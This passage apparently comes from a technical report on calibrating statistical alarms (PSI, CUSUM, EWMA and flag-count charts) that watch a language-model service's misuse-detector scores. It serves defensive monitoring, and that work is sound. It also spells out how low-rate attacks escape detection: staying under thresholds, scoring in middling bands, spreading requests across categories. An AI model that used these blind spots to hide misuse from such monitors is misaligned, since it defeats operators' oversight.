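| Scores in each window | Average PSI with no change | 5% alarm threshold | Mixing rate detected half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | about 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | about 5% |
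| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | about 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | 0.000034 | about 0.14% |

With 100 scores in each window, the average PSI under unchanged traffic is above 0.1. By the chi-square approximation, PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance in 83% of comparisons and 0.25 in 19%. With 1,000 scores in each window, it would exceed 0.1 about once in ten million comparisons. Lewis's lower limit of 0.1 gives a 5% false-alarm rate only when each window holds about 340 scores.

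Potgieter and colleagues found the same two faults by simulation, treating the reference shares as known exactly. With ten equal bins, 50 observations and no change in the population, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of a million simulated samples. They then changed the population so that its true index was 0.1. With 500 observations, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 0.03% of samples, because a larger sample brings the measurement closer to 0.1. A bank might be content to investigate such a change without rebuilding its model. But in the top-bin example, a true index of 0.1 means that one request in eight is an attack, and an operator who waited for 0.25 would almost never receive an alarm.

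Calibration can go wrong if the operator treats a small reference window as exact. The rescaled index reduces to m × PSI when the reference window is much larger than the live window. Ba shows that using this shorter formula for two windows of equal size raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32% with five bins. By the same calculation, the rate would be about 49% with ten bins.

### Where to put the bins

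Bins that hold equal shares of requests make changes in the number of flags hard to detect. In the earlier example, ten attacks raise the number of flags in 10,000 requests from 5 to 15. With bins of 10% each, those flags share the top bin with about 1,000 ordinary requests, and the PSI is 0.000009. If the operator puts scores above the detection threshold in a separate bin, the same ten attacks give a PSI of 0.0011, more than a hundred times as high.

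Even that value is below the calibrated alarm threshold, which is 0.0018 for eleven bins and 10,000 live scores, assuming a very large reference sample. The threshold has to allow for the other ten bins, which contribute mostly chance variation. With only two bins, above and below the detection threshold, the alarm threshold falls to about 0.0004 and the attack exceeds it. But two-bin PSI only measures change in the fraction of scores flagged, which is simpler to track by counting flags.

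Narrow tail bins are also noisy. Ba cites a rule of thumb that the chi-square approximation requires an expected count of at least 5 in each bin. A bin that holds 0.05% of traffic meets this only if the window has at least 10,000 scores. In a window of 1,000 scores, the expected count is 0.5, and the bin would be empty in about 61% of windows. P_j is then zero, its logarithm is undefined, and the index becomes infinite, a failure that du Pisanie and colleagues also describe.

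PSI can often fail to have a finite value if software chooses the bins. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* compared 1,000 values from a normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from the same distribution, shifted by up to 2.5 standard deviations. With automatic equal-width bins, PSI was finite in only 4 of 1,800 runs. With four wide bins, it was mostly finite, except in some runs with small samples and large shifts.

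Each way of handling empty bins has a drawback. Potgieter and colleagues define PSI so that a bin with no live scores drops out of the sum, but then a group of requests can disappear without its own bin adding anything to the index. The unstable population indicator adds a small constant to both shares inside the logarithm, which keeps the result finite but makes it depend on the constant when a bin is nearly empty. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that allows empty bins and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that this measure is less sensitive to shifts, though it also avoids the false alarms that a single sparse bin can cause in PSI.

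Tied scores can also prevent the operator from getting ten equal bins, because Minitab's procedure puts tied values in the same bin. If a detector rounds its scores and gives most harmless requests the same value near zero, one bin could hold most of the traffic. The operator should choose the bin boundaries from reference traffic and keep them fixed, since recalculating them from live scores would hide some of the change.

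### A summary of the traffic mix

PSI is more useful for describing large changes in who is using a service, and for what. In one of Ba's simulated examples, a bank's language model sorts customers' prompts into five categories. In one week, balance inquiries rise from 25% to 40% of prompts, requests for information fall from 20% to 11%, and the "other" category falls from 15% to 7%. The two remaining categories change less. The formula gives a PSI of 0.20, of which balance inquiries contribute 0.07, "other" 0.06 and requests for information 0.05. A reader can quickly see that the mix has changed and which categories account for most of the change.

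The PSI can also be calculated for categories with no natural order, such as the language of a request or the product it came through. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that the KS test is hard to use on such data because its curves depend on an order. An operator could therefore compare the PSI of the misuse scores with the PSI for language and product. If the scores and the share of requests from a coding tool changed on the same day, the operator could reasonably start by investigating the tool, though an attacker might also be using it.

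The index cannot identify the cause of a shift by itself. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. When a new lender checks everyone's record for marketing purposes, every potential customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. A language-model update that raised every probe score would likewise make traffic look more like misuse, even if users' behaviour had not changed.

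### From a summary to a calibrated alarm

Before using PSI as an alarm, the operator has to choose the bins, the window sizes and an acceptable false-alarm rate, and derive the threshold from them. In a simple procedure from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the operator draws many samples of the live window's size from the reference shares, calculates PSI for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. If the reference is not much larger than the live window, the operator must redraw the reference in the simulation as well.

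As with the KS monitor, the operator should sample whole conversations instead of single requests. If every conversation contributed ten identical scores, the PSI expected by chance would be about ten times as large as with independent scores. Sampling from several days would include some of the ordinary day-to-day variation. At the 5% level, an operator who checks one new window a day should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

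On a large service, even a correctly calibrated alarm will react to changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a population of 100,000 that goes from 50% men to 50.5%. Their KS test rejected stability with a p-value of 0.15%. The PSI is only 0.0001, but multiplied by 100,000 it comes to 10, well above the 5% chi-square limit of 3.84 for two groups, so calibrated PSI would also raise an alarm.

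Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, instead of whether anything has changed. They replace PSI with a similar sum, Σ (P_j − q_j)²/q_j, and base its thresholds on the largest value that changes within the tolerance could produce. But their recommended δ is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With ten equal bins, a million requests and the multiplier from their banking examples, δ would be about 0.02 percentage points, so the test would still react to very small changes.

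An operator could instead fix δ at a level that matters in practice, such as one percentage point per bin. This would prevent many alarms about harmless changes, but it would also make small attacks acceptable by definition. In the top-bin example, an attack can reach about 1.1% of traffic before any bin moves by more than one point. On a service with a million requests a day, that is about 11,000 attack requests.

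## Cumulative-sum charts for attacks hidden in a small share of traffic

An attack that makes up 0.1% of requests hardly changes any single window of scores, but it pushes every window in the same direction for as long as it lasts. Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts detect this shift by adding up small excesses over the normal level until the total is too large to plausibly be chance. E. S. Page introduced them in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) for inspecting factory output. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that alarms of this kind should become central tools for monitoring deployed language models, but it reports no experiments. The main evidence on misuse scores is one small simulation by Leong.

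### Adding up small excesses

Suppose the monitor makes one check a minute. At each check it takes the average score of that minute's requests, subtracts the reference mean and divides by the reference standard deviation of such averages. Call the result z_t (it has nothing to do with the raw sum z inside a probe). In normal traffic z_t averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The CUSUM statistic starts at zero and changes with each check:

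S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds the threshold h. A small allowance, k, is subtracted at each check. Normal checks therefore add −k on average, and S_t keeps falling back to zero unless the scores have risen by more than k. Without the floor at zero, a quiet month would build up a large negative total that an attack would have to cancel before the monitor could raise an alarm.

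Here are eight checks with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The last column shows a second statistic, E_t, explained below.

| Check | z_t | z_t − k | S_t | E_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0.0 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.1 (alarm) | 1.01 |

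The highest z_t in any single check is 1.9, which normal traffic exceeds about 3% of the time. A chart that applied the usual limit of three standard deviations to each check separately would not have raised an alarm.

The final value, 5.1, is the sum of z_t − k over checks 3 to 8. In general, S_t is the largest such sum over all stretches of checks that end at the current one, or zero if every sum is negative. A CUSUM chart therefore covers windows of every length at once while storing only one number. With a fixed window, the operator must guess the length. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is one standard error in a window of 16 checks, which is easy to miss, and four in a window of 256. But the longer window dilutes a large attack with hours of older, normal traffic.

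The chart also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, which is the first check after the last zero (check 3 in the table). This estimate can be wrong. In a worked example by Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the mean rises at sample 11 and the chart raises an alarm at sample 13, but the last zero is at sample 7, so the rule dates the change to sample 8, three samples too early. A rough date would still help an investigator decide which requests to read first.

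### The exponentially weighted moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts proposed in 1959, also combines evidence from many checks:

E_t = (1 − λ) E_{t−1} + λ z_t

The newest check has weight λ, the one before it λ(1 − λ), and so on. With λ = 0.05, the weight halves about every 14 checks. The last column of the table uses λ = 0.2, for which E_t has a standard deviation of √(λ/(2 − λ)) = 0.33 in normal traffic. E_t reaches 1.01 at check 8, just over three standard deviations, so an alarm threshold of three standard deviations would trigger at the same check as CUSUM.

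The two charts weight old scores differently. EWMA weights fade at a fixed rate set by λ, which acts much like the length of a window. CUSUM gives full weight to every score since it was last at zero and ignores earlier ones. If scores are low just before an attack, E_t starts below zero and has further to rise, a delay that S_t avoids because it cannot fall below zero. However, E_t is easier to read because it estimates the current level of the scores.

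### Setting the alarm threshold

The average run length is the expected number of checks before an alarm. In normal traffic it should be long, since every alarm is then false. For independent, normally distributed inputs, the statistician David Siegmund derived a good approximation. With b = h + 1.166,

average run length ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²)

Replacing k with k − δ in the same formula gives the average detection delay after the mean rises by δ standard deviations. When δ equals k, the formula reduces to b². The results below are for k = 0.5 and one check a minute.

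| h | Checks between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 938 | 16 hours | 10 checks |
| 7 | 7,020 | 5 days | 14 checks |
| 8.8 | 43,200 | 30 days | 18 checks |

Raising the alarm threshold h by 1 multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 and delays detection by only two checks. An operator who accepts eight more minutes of delay can therefore go from more than one false alarm a day to one a month.

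The best k depends on the size of the shift, δ, that the operator most wants to find. Bourazas gives the rule k = δ/2. Both charts in the next table average 43,200 checks between false alarms, but one suits shifts of 1 standard deviation and the other suits shifts of 0.25 standard deviations.

| Shift in standard deviations | Delay with k = 0.5, h = 8.8 | Delay with k = 0.125, h = 27.7 |
|---|---|---|
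| 0.25 | 1,130 checks | 199 checks |
| 0.5 | 100 checks | 73 checks |
| 1 | 18 checks | 32 checks |

The smaller k is better for hidden attacks. With it, the chart detects the smallest shift more than 15 hours sooner and the largest only a quarter of an hour later.

Setting k to zero can work well on short streams but would be a mistake on one that never ends. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM with k = 0 to the model's uncertainty about each successive token, to find machine-written attack text inside a single prompt. In one example, averages over short windows never cross their threshold, but the CUSUM statistic does. *SafeDream* (2026) accumulates risk scores over the turns of one conversation and subtracts only the average for benign conversations, which again leaves no allowance. Prompts and conversations end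 before chance variation builds up much. By Siegmund's formula, a live service with k = 0 needs h ≈ 207 to keep false alarms to one a month, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 207 checks instead of 18.

The chart described so far reacts only to rises in scores, and a fall makes an alarm even less likely. In one of Bourazas's examples, a fall of a quarter of a standard deviation lengthens the average run before an alarm from 200 checks to about 970. A second chart with the signs reversed detects falls. The false-alarm frequencies of the two charts add up, so to keep the total at one false alarm a month, each chart must average 86,400 checks between false alarms. This raises h from 8.8 to about 9.5 and adds little more than one check of delay.

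### What can shorten the run length

The formula assumes that the operator knows the reference mean exactly. In practice the operator estimates it from a limited number of checks. With 100 reference checks, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If it is too low by that amount, every z_t is 0.1 too high, and the average run at h = 8.8 falls from 43,200 checks to about 9,100, or one false alarm roughly every six days. With 10,000 reference checks, about a week of data, the typical error is 0.01, and the average run falls only to about 37,000 checks. A lasting rise of 0.1 in the scores of harmless traffic has the same effect as a reference mean that is 0.1 too low, and no amount of reference data prevents it.

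Dependence between checks can distort the false alarm rate more. Bourazas tests a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 checks on average. When each measurement tends to keep half of the previous one's deviation from the mean, false alarms come every 38 checks on average. When each measurement instead tends to deviate half as far in the opposite direction, the average rises to 743 checks, and the chart becomes slow to detect real changes. The standard remedy is to predict each measurement from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors.

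More variable traffic also causes alarms. For the same chart, Bourazas calculates that an alarm comes after only about 15 checks on average when the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same. An operator who gets an alarm from a chart of average scores can't conclude that the average has risen.

### What the optimality results guarantee

In 1971 Gary Lorden defined the best chart as the one with the shortest worst-case average delay among all alarm rules whose average run length in normal traffic is at least some chosen value. In the worst case, the change comes at the least convenient time and after the least helpful sequence of earlier data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts his proof that CUSUM approaches this optimum as the chosen run length grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved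 that CUSUM is exactly optimal even for finite run lengths, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) confirms that this result holds under Lorden's criterion.

A CUSUM chart takes longest, on average, to detect a change that occurs when S_t is at zero. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) points out that one can therefore calculate the worst-case delay by starting the chart at zero when the change occurs. The delays in the tables above all assume this starting point, so they are worst-case averages in Lorden's sense, and individual delays can be much longer.

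The proof applies to a general form of the chart, which adds

ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

at each check. Here f₀ is the probability density of the measurement before the change and f₁ its density afterwards. If both are normal with the same spread and the mean rises by δ, this becomes the earlier formula with k = δ/2, apart from a change of scale. The guarantee thus requires that measurements be independent, that they follow f₀ until the change and f₁ from then on, and that the operator know both. An operator can estimate f₀ from normal traffic. But f₁ depends on the scores of an attack that nobody has seen yet, and on how much of the traffic it will make up.

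Using the wrong distributions can delay detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied the method to a stream of tokens to detect when a model starts to make things up. A CUSUM that fitted normal distributions to 33 features, ignoring correlations between them, took 41 tokens to react, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.3. A single misuse score has no such correlations, so the added delay should be smaller, but probe scores that cluster near zero are also far from normally distributed.

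An attack may also change after it begins, for example if the attacker sends more requests every hour. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) extends the theory to data that keep changing after the change point, but the operator still needs a model of how the attack grows.

### Leong's simulation of low-rate attacks

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong compared the KS monitor with CUSUM and EWMA charts on streams of 5,000 simulated scores. In each stream, an attack made up a constant share of requests. This share, the mixing rate, took one of eight values from 4% to 30%. Every request counted as one check. The CUSUM chart used k = 0.5 and the EWMA chart used λ = 0.05. The table shows the lowest mixing rate at which each method detected at least 80% of attacks, with the average delays.

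| Method | Lowest rate detected | Delay at that rate | Delay at a 12% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 requests | 1,421 requests |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 requests | 88 requests |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 requests | 97 requests |

When attacks made up 12% of traffic, the CUSUM chart detected every attack and the KS monitor only 55%. About 11 attack requests had passed by the time CUSUM raised an alarm, compared with about 170 for KS. At 4%, about 37 had passed before the alarm with either CUSUM or EWMA. The test included no rate below 4%, so these two charts might also detect attacks at lower rates.

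CUSUM took more than ten times as long to detect an attack at 4% of traffic as one at 12%, probably because k was too large for such a weak attack. Leong measured a standard deviation of 0.087 for this classifier's scores on harmless prompts. Scores run from 0 to 1, so if the simulated scores had the same spread, an attack at 4% could raise the mean by at most 0.46 standard deviations. With k = 0.5, S_t would still tend to fall after the attack began, and only a chance run of high scores would trigger an alarm. A smaller k would probably have shortened the delay.

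The simulation was easier than real traffic in several respects. Leong drew scores from a normal distribution instead of replaying measured ones. The distribution was fitted to the DeBERTa classifier's results on paraphrased prompts and cut off at the ends of the score range. All the detectors started when the attack began, so none had to run through normal traffic first. Leong set the thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5% per stream, but on fresh attack-free streams the rates were 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA. These differences can't explain why KS did worst, because its threshold was the most permissive of the three. With only 50 attack-free streams and 20 streams at each mixing rate, small differences such as that between 917 and 931 are not meaningful.

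The comparison also put KS at a disadvantage by keeping its window at 100 scores. By the earlier formula, a KS monitor would need at least 2,300 scores in each window to detect a 4% attack even in the best case, and Leong didn't try windows of that length. The results therefore support choosing CUSUM over KS with a short window, but not over every KS monitor. They also cover only one uniform source of harmless prompts. On mixed harmless traffic, two runs of Leong's CUSUM chart gave conflicting false-alarm rates.

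### Counting flags instead of averaging scores

An operator can track any measurement with a CUSUM chart, and the choice of measurement may matter more than the choice of chart. Suppose a detector normally flags 0.1% of requests, or 100 in every 100,000. If flags occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here 10. An attack that adds 100 flagged requests doubles the count, an increase of ten standard deviations.

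A Poisson CUSUM chart adds up flags. If the normal count per check is λ₀ and the operator wants to detect a rise to λ₁, the allowance is

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

A service with a million requests a day handles about 694 a minute, of which this detector flags 0.69 on average. To detect a doubling to 1.39, the formula gives k = 1.0. Each minute, the chart adds the number of new flags to its running total and subtracts one, but never goes below zero. An alarm threshold of about 12 keeps false alarms to roughly one a month. The operator can't set the false-alarm rate exactly because flags are whole numbers, and raising the threshold by one flag doubles the average time between false alarms.

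To compare CUSUM with the other methods on the same attack, suppose harmless scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Attack requests make up 0.1% of traffic and all score 0.95. The CUSUM rows are approximate and allow one false alarm a month. The KS row uses the best-case calculation from earlier, with a 5% chance of error in a single comparison.

| Method | Time to alarm | Attack requests by then |
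|---|---|---|
| KS, two equal windows | almost 4 days | 3,700 |
| CUSUM of average scores, k = 0.125 | 3 hours | 130 |
| CUSUM of flag counts | 30 minutes | 20 |

Averaging accounts for most of the difference between the first two rows, because an average, unlike the KS statistic, depends on how far the attack's scores are above normal. Counting flags does better still because it excludes the chance variation in scores among the 99.9% of harmless requests that fall below the threshold.

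Flag counts are also unaffected by some harmless changes. In the earlier example of the security students, a chart of average scores would soon raise an alarm, but the flag count would not change.

These calculations treat flags as independent, but flags often come in groups, as when one user rephrases a refused request several times. If every flagged user caused four flags, the standard deviation would be 20 instead of 10, and the extra 100 flags would amount to five standard deviations. The operator should therefore either estimate the standard deviation from past counts, rather than take the square root of the mean, or count users with at least one flag.

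The chart also needs the normal flag rate to stay steady. An attack that makes up 0.02% of traffic raises the flag rate by only a fifth. A Poisson chart could in principle detect this after about seven hours, or 56 attack requests, but harmless traffic can easily raise the rate as much. Constitutional Classifiers++ reports flag rates on WildChat and on production traffic that differ by far more than a fifth.

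### Counting at several score levels

Flag counts don't register attacks that score below the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and a new attack scores 0.8, the count stays the same however many requests the attacker sends. A detector is most likely to give such middling scores to an attack that only partly resembles its training examples, which is a reason not to rely on the flag count alone.

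The operator can instead count the requests in several score bands. The last three columns show how much each measurement rises, in units of its own standard deviation, when 100 attack requests are added to 100,000 ordinary ones at the same hypothetical service.

| Score of the attack requests | Ordinary requests in that band | Flag count | Average score | Count in that band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
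| 0.95 | 100 above 0.9 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 400 from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1,500 from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 98,000 below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |

In the first three rows, the count in the right band gives a stronger signal than the average score. The advantage shrinks as more ordinary requests fall in the band. In the last row, the attack gets scores similar to those of harmless traffic, so no count helps, as with the suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa in Leong's experiments.

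The operator could run a separate chart for each band, since nobody knows in advance which one an attack will fall in. Three charts with the same run length together raise up to three times as many false alarms as one, so each needs an average run three times as long to keep the total from rising. For charts of standardised counts with k = 0.5, tripling the run length raises h by about 1.1 and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by about two checks. This short delay is worth accepting because the charts cover attacks that the flag count would miss completely.

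A single chart can also combine the bands using the general formula, with f₀ and f₁ as the shares of requests in each band before and during an attack. Suppose the operator prepares for an attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic, with a quarter of its requests scoring above 0.9, half between 0.7 and 0.9, and a quarter between 0.5 and 0.7. A flagged request then adds 0.22 to the total, a request in the next band down adds 0.12, and one in the band below that adds 0.016. Every request below 0.5 subtracts 0.001. These weights are optimal only if the attack has this profile. If an attack's requests all scored 0.6, each would add less than a tenth as much as a flagged request, and the separate chart for that band would probably raise an alarm sooner.

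## Ordinary traffic that sets off alarms, and how to set an alarm budget

Each of these monitors takes its alarm threshold from a sample of harmless traffic, which may be more uniform than live traffic. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong measured the effect of this difference using 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources: WildGuardMix (the labelled safety dataset used in the main experiment), OpenAssistant chats, code, creative writing, and multi-turn conversations. DeBERTa, one of the small classifiers from the main experiment, scored all the prompts. With a threshold set on uniform traffic, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate per stream rose from 4.3% on that traffic to 23.4% on the mixture. When Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

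Mixed traffic causes false alarms when the reference and live windows contain different mixtures of sources, which happens on a live service whenever one group of users is more active than usual. If both windows drew at random from the same mixture, the KS statistic would vary about as much as on uniform traffic. A recalibrated threshold has to be high enough to avoid alarms from differences in the mixture, so it will also miss attacks that shift the scores by the same amount.

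Creative writing was the main cause of the extra alarms. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts above 0.5, its threshold for classifying a prompt as unsafe. Leong removed every prompt above that threshold before running the test, which left 282 of roughly 740 creative prompts. The distribution of these low-scoring prompts was still different enough for the KS monitor to detect.

An operator can't apply this filter to live traffic without knowing which high-scoring requests are harmless. The test left out the harmless requests most likely to cause alarms, so 23.4% may be too low for this classifier on real traffic. If creative writing grew from 15% to 20% of requests, the share of all traffic that DeBERTa scores as unsafe would rise by about three percentage points. A probe trained on one narrow kind of misuse might flag fiction less often. The final mixture contained only about 2% code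 instead of the planned 15%, so the result is a poor guide to services that many programmers use.

The evidence on CUSUM charts is contradictory. In one run on the mixed traffic, the false-alarm rate rose to about 100%, which Leong attributes to a calibration failure caused by the mixture's heavier tail. In another run of nominally the same experiment, it rose from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about how CUSUM performs on mixed traffic.

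A small difference in set-up could produce both results. The chart will almost certainly raise a false alarm if the average score of harmless mixed traffic exceeds the reference mean by more than the chart's allowance, which was only about 0.044 on DeBERTa's score scale. This is only a guess, but if two runs estimated the reference mean from different traffic, the gap could be larger than the allowance in one run and smaller in the other.

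### More traffic does not average the variation away

On a large service, chance has little effect on the share of requests that a detector flags, but real differences between ordinary days don't shrink in the same way as traffic grows. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 harmless requests on an average day. If chance were the only source of variation, the daily count would follow a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. An alarm limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 1,095 flags, and ordinary traffic would exceed it about once in two years.

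Now suppose that harmless demand also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 10%, or 100 flags. Independent sources of variation add as squares:

√(32² + 100²) ≈ 105

The limit of 1,095 is then only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. About 18% of ordinary days exceed it, or 67 false alarms a year. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger services.

| Harmless flags on an average day | Standard deviation from chance alone | Standard deviation with 10% variation in demand | Ordinary days above the Poisson limit |
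|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 105 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 10,005 | 46% |

Ten times as much traffic roughly triples the variation from chance but multiplies the variation in demand by ten. On the largest service in the table, the Poisson limit is so close to the mean that almost half of ordinary days exceed it. A limit that allows for the real variation has to grow nearly in proportion to traffic, so an attacker can hide more flagged requests below it.

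An attack that doubles the flag count from 1,000 to 2,000 is still more than nine standard deviations from an ordinary day. But one that raises it by a fifth, which a Poisson CUSUM chart could in principle detect within hours, is now less than two standard deviations away. The baseline for any of these charts must therefore include the variation between real days as well as chance variation.

### Explain the variation before widening the limits

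An operator can remove the variation caused by total traffic by dividing the number of flags by the number of requests and charting the share. If flags rise by 10% because the whole service is 10% busier, that share stays the same. The remaining variation comes from who is using the service and what they are asking for.

People who monitor public health have the same difficulty with large samples. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* charts the share of tests that came back positive. It repeats a warning from Laney, who devised the chart, that very large samples can put the control limits too close together and make too many points look unusual. Laney's remedy is to measure how much the share really varies from one period to the next. Let p_i be the share on day i, p̄ the average share and n_i the number of requests that day. Then

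σ_i = √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n_i)

z_i = (p_i − p̄) / σ_i

σ_z = average of |z_i − z_(i−1)| / 1.128

and the limits are p̄ ± 3 σ_i σ_z. If chance were the only source of variation, σ_z would be about 1. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of a million daily requests, and that the share itself varies by 10% at random from day to day. Then σ_z is about 3.3, and the upper limit rises from 1,095 flags to about 1,315.

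An operator can first check whether this correction is necessary. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project to improve how a group of hospitals prescribes intravenous fluids, calculated the ratio of the observed variation to the variation the binomial distribution predicts. The ratio exceeded its 95% upper confidence limit in every sample, so the team switched to Laney's chart to avoid false alarms.

Laney's formula uses only the changes between neighbouring days, so it can miss slower patterns. Suppose the flag share has one level from Monday to Friday and another at weekends. Only two of the seven day-to-day changes in a week are large, so σ_z is only 56% of the true spread. The operator would still get too many alarms.

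Wider limits can also hide real problems. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares results from 41 institutions. Several looked like outliers before a correction for excess variation, but only one stood out as worse than expected afterwards. The correction may have removed false alarms, but it would also hide any institutions that really were somewhat worse. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, warns that systematic differences may remain among units within the widened limits. At the hypothetical service, the daily count would usually stay within the limit of 1,315 even if an attack added 200 flags a day.

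*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that analysts should look for missing variables that explain the excess variation, and correct for it statistically only as a last resort. For a misuse monitor, two obvious candidates are the time of the week and the type of traffic.

A seasonal baseline compares Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings instead of with the average hour. Suppose demand varies with a standard deviation of 100 flags, and a regular weekly pattern has a standard deviation of 80. Because variances add, removing the pattern leaves a standard deviation of 60. With chance variation included, the total falls from 105 to 68, so any attack is about one and a half times as many standard deviations above the baseline.

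The operator has to estimate that pattern from limited history. With eight weeks of data, a separate baseline for each of the week's 168 hours would be estimated from only eight values, and its error would typically be about a third of a standard deviation. In the earlier CUSUM example, an error of only a tenth of a standard deviation made false alarms almost five times as frequent. The operator can instead estimate one factor for each day of the week and one for each hour of the day. This requires about 30 estimates rather than 168, so each is much more precise. This method assumes that Sunday has the same daily rhythm as Tuesday, which the operator should check. Holidays and the start of university terms need their own entries in the calendar.

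Charting each type of traffic separately can help even more. In the earlier example of the Gemini probe, growth in long harmless prompts raised the overall share of flags by almost half. Separate charts of the flag rates for short and long prompts would have stayed level, because neither rate changed. The growth in long prompts would appear on a different chart, which tracks the mix of traffic and has no direct connection with misuse.

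Splitting traffic also makes an attack through a single tool easier to see. Suppose one coding tool normally produces 100 of the 1,000 daily flags, with the same 10% variation in demand, and an attacker sends 100 flagged requests through it. Those requests raise the count for all traffic by about one standard deviation, but raise the tool's own count by seven.

The best categories are ones that users can't easily change, such as the product a request came through. An attacker who can choose the category can pick the busiest one or spread requests over several. Very small categories have few flags, and a chart that normally shows one flag a week gives only a rough idea of whether anything has changed.

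### From tolerable false alarms to a threshold

Even after these adjustments, some ordinary days will be unusual enough to set off alarms, so the operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which describes a monitor for models that output probabilities, recommends setting the significance level by how many false alarms the operator can tolerate in the long run rather than by convention. For a misuse team, that number depends mainly on staff time. If an investigation takes two analysts a day, the team can handle one false alarm a month but not one a day. Because some false alarms will continue, Leong recommends using alarms to prompt investigation, not automatic enforcement.

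The operator can then find the threshold by replaying past traffic. From 26 weeks of stored scores, the operator draws four whole weeks at random and joins them into a simulated month. The monitor runs on that month exactly as it would run live, and the operator records the highest value its statistic reaches. After repeating this a thousand times, the operator can choose a threshold that is exceeded by only the share of maxima the alarm budget allows. The KS thresholds described earlier also came from stream maxima, but those streams contained only uniform harmless prompts.

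Replaying whole weeks of traffic keeps conversations together and preserves the differences between night and day and between weekdays and weekends. Shuffling individual requests would destroy all of this. At the hypothetical service, daily flag counts in shuffled traffic would have a standard deviation of 32, so the operator would choose a threshold that real traffic exceeds every week.

If false alarms occur independently at an average of r a month, a month has none with probability e^(−r), so the threshold should be that percentile of the monthly maxima. The last column below gives this threshold for a chart of daily flag counts, assuming the counts are normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 105.

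| Average false alarms | Chance on an ordinary day | Percentile of monthly maxima | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 3.3% | 37th | 1,192 flags |
| One a quarter | 1.1% | 72nd | 1,240 flags |
| One a year | 0.27% | 92nd | 1,291 flags |

The 37th percentile is this low because an average of one false alarm a month means that most months have at least one. An operator who uses the 95th percentile out of habit gets a false alarm only about once in 20 months, but attackers can do more without setting off the alarm.

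A thousand simulated months still contain only 26 weeks of information. If a product launch made one of those weeks very unusual, that week will appear in about 14% of the simulated months, so it will determine the threshold for a budget of one false alarm a year. The operator has to judge whether another such launch is likely, and will need a longer history, rather than more simulation, to judge it better.

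The history may also contain attacks that nobody noticed, in which case the threshold will treat similar attacks as normal. Operators should remove confirmed incidents before the replay but keep harmless days that look strange, because the threshold has to allow for them and removing them would repeat the problem with Leong's filter.

### Several charts sharing one budget

An operator who follows this advice for three score bands and four products will have twelve charts, so to keep the total at one false alarm a month, each chart can have only one a year. On the chart of all flags, this would raise the threshold from 1,192 to 1,291 flags a day, so an attack would have to add about 100 more flags a day to set off an alarm. The separate charts are still worthwhile if they make attacks stand out as clearly as in the coding tool example.

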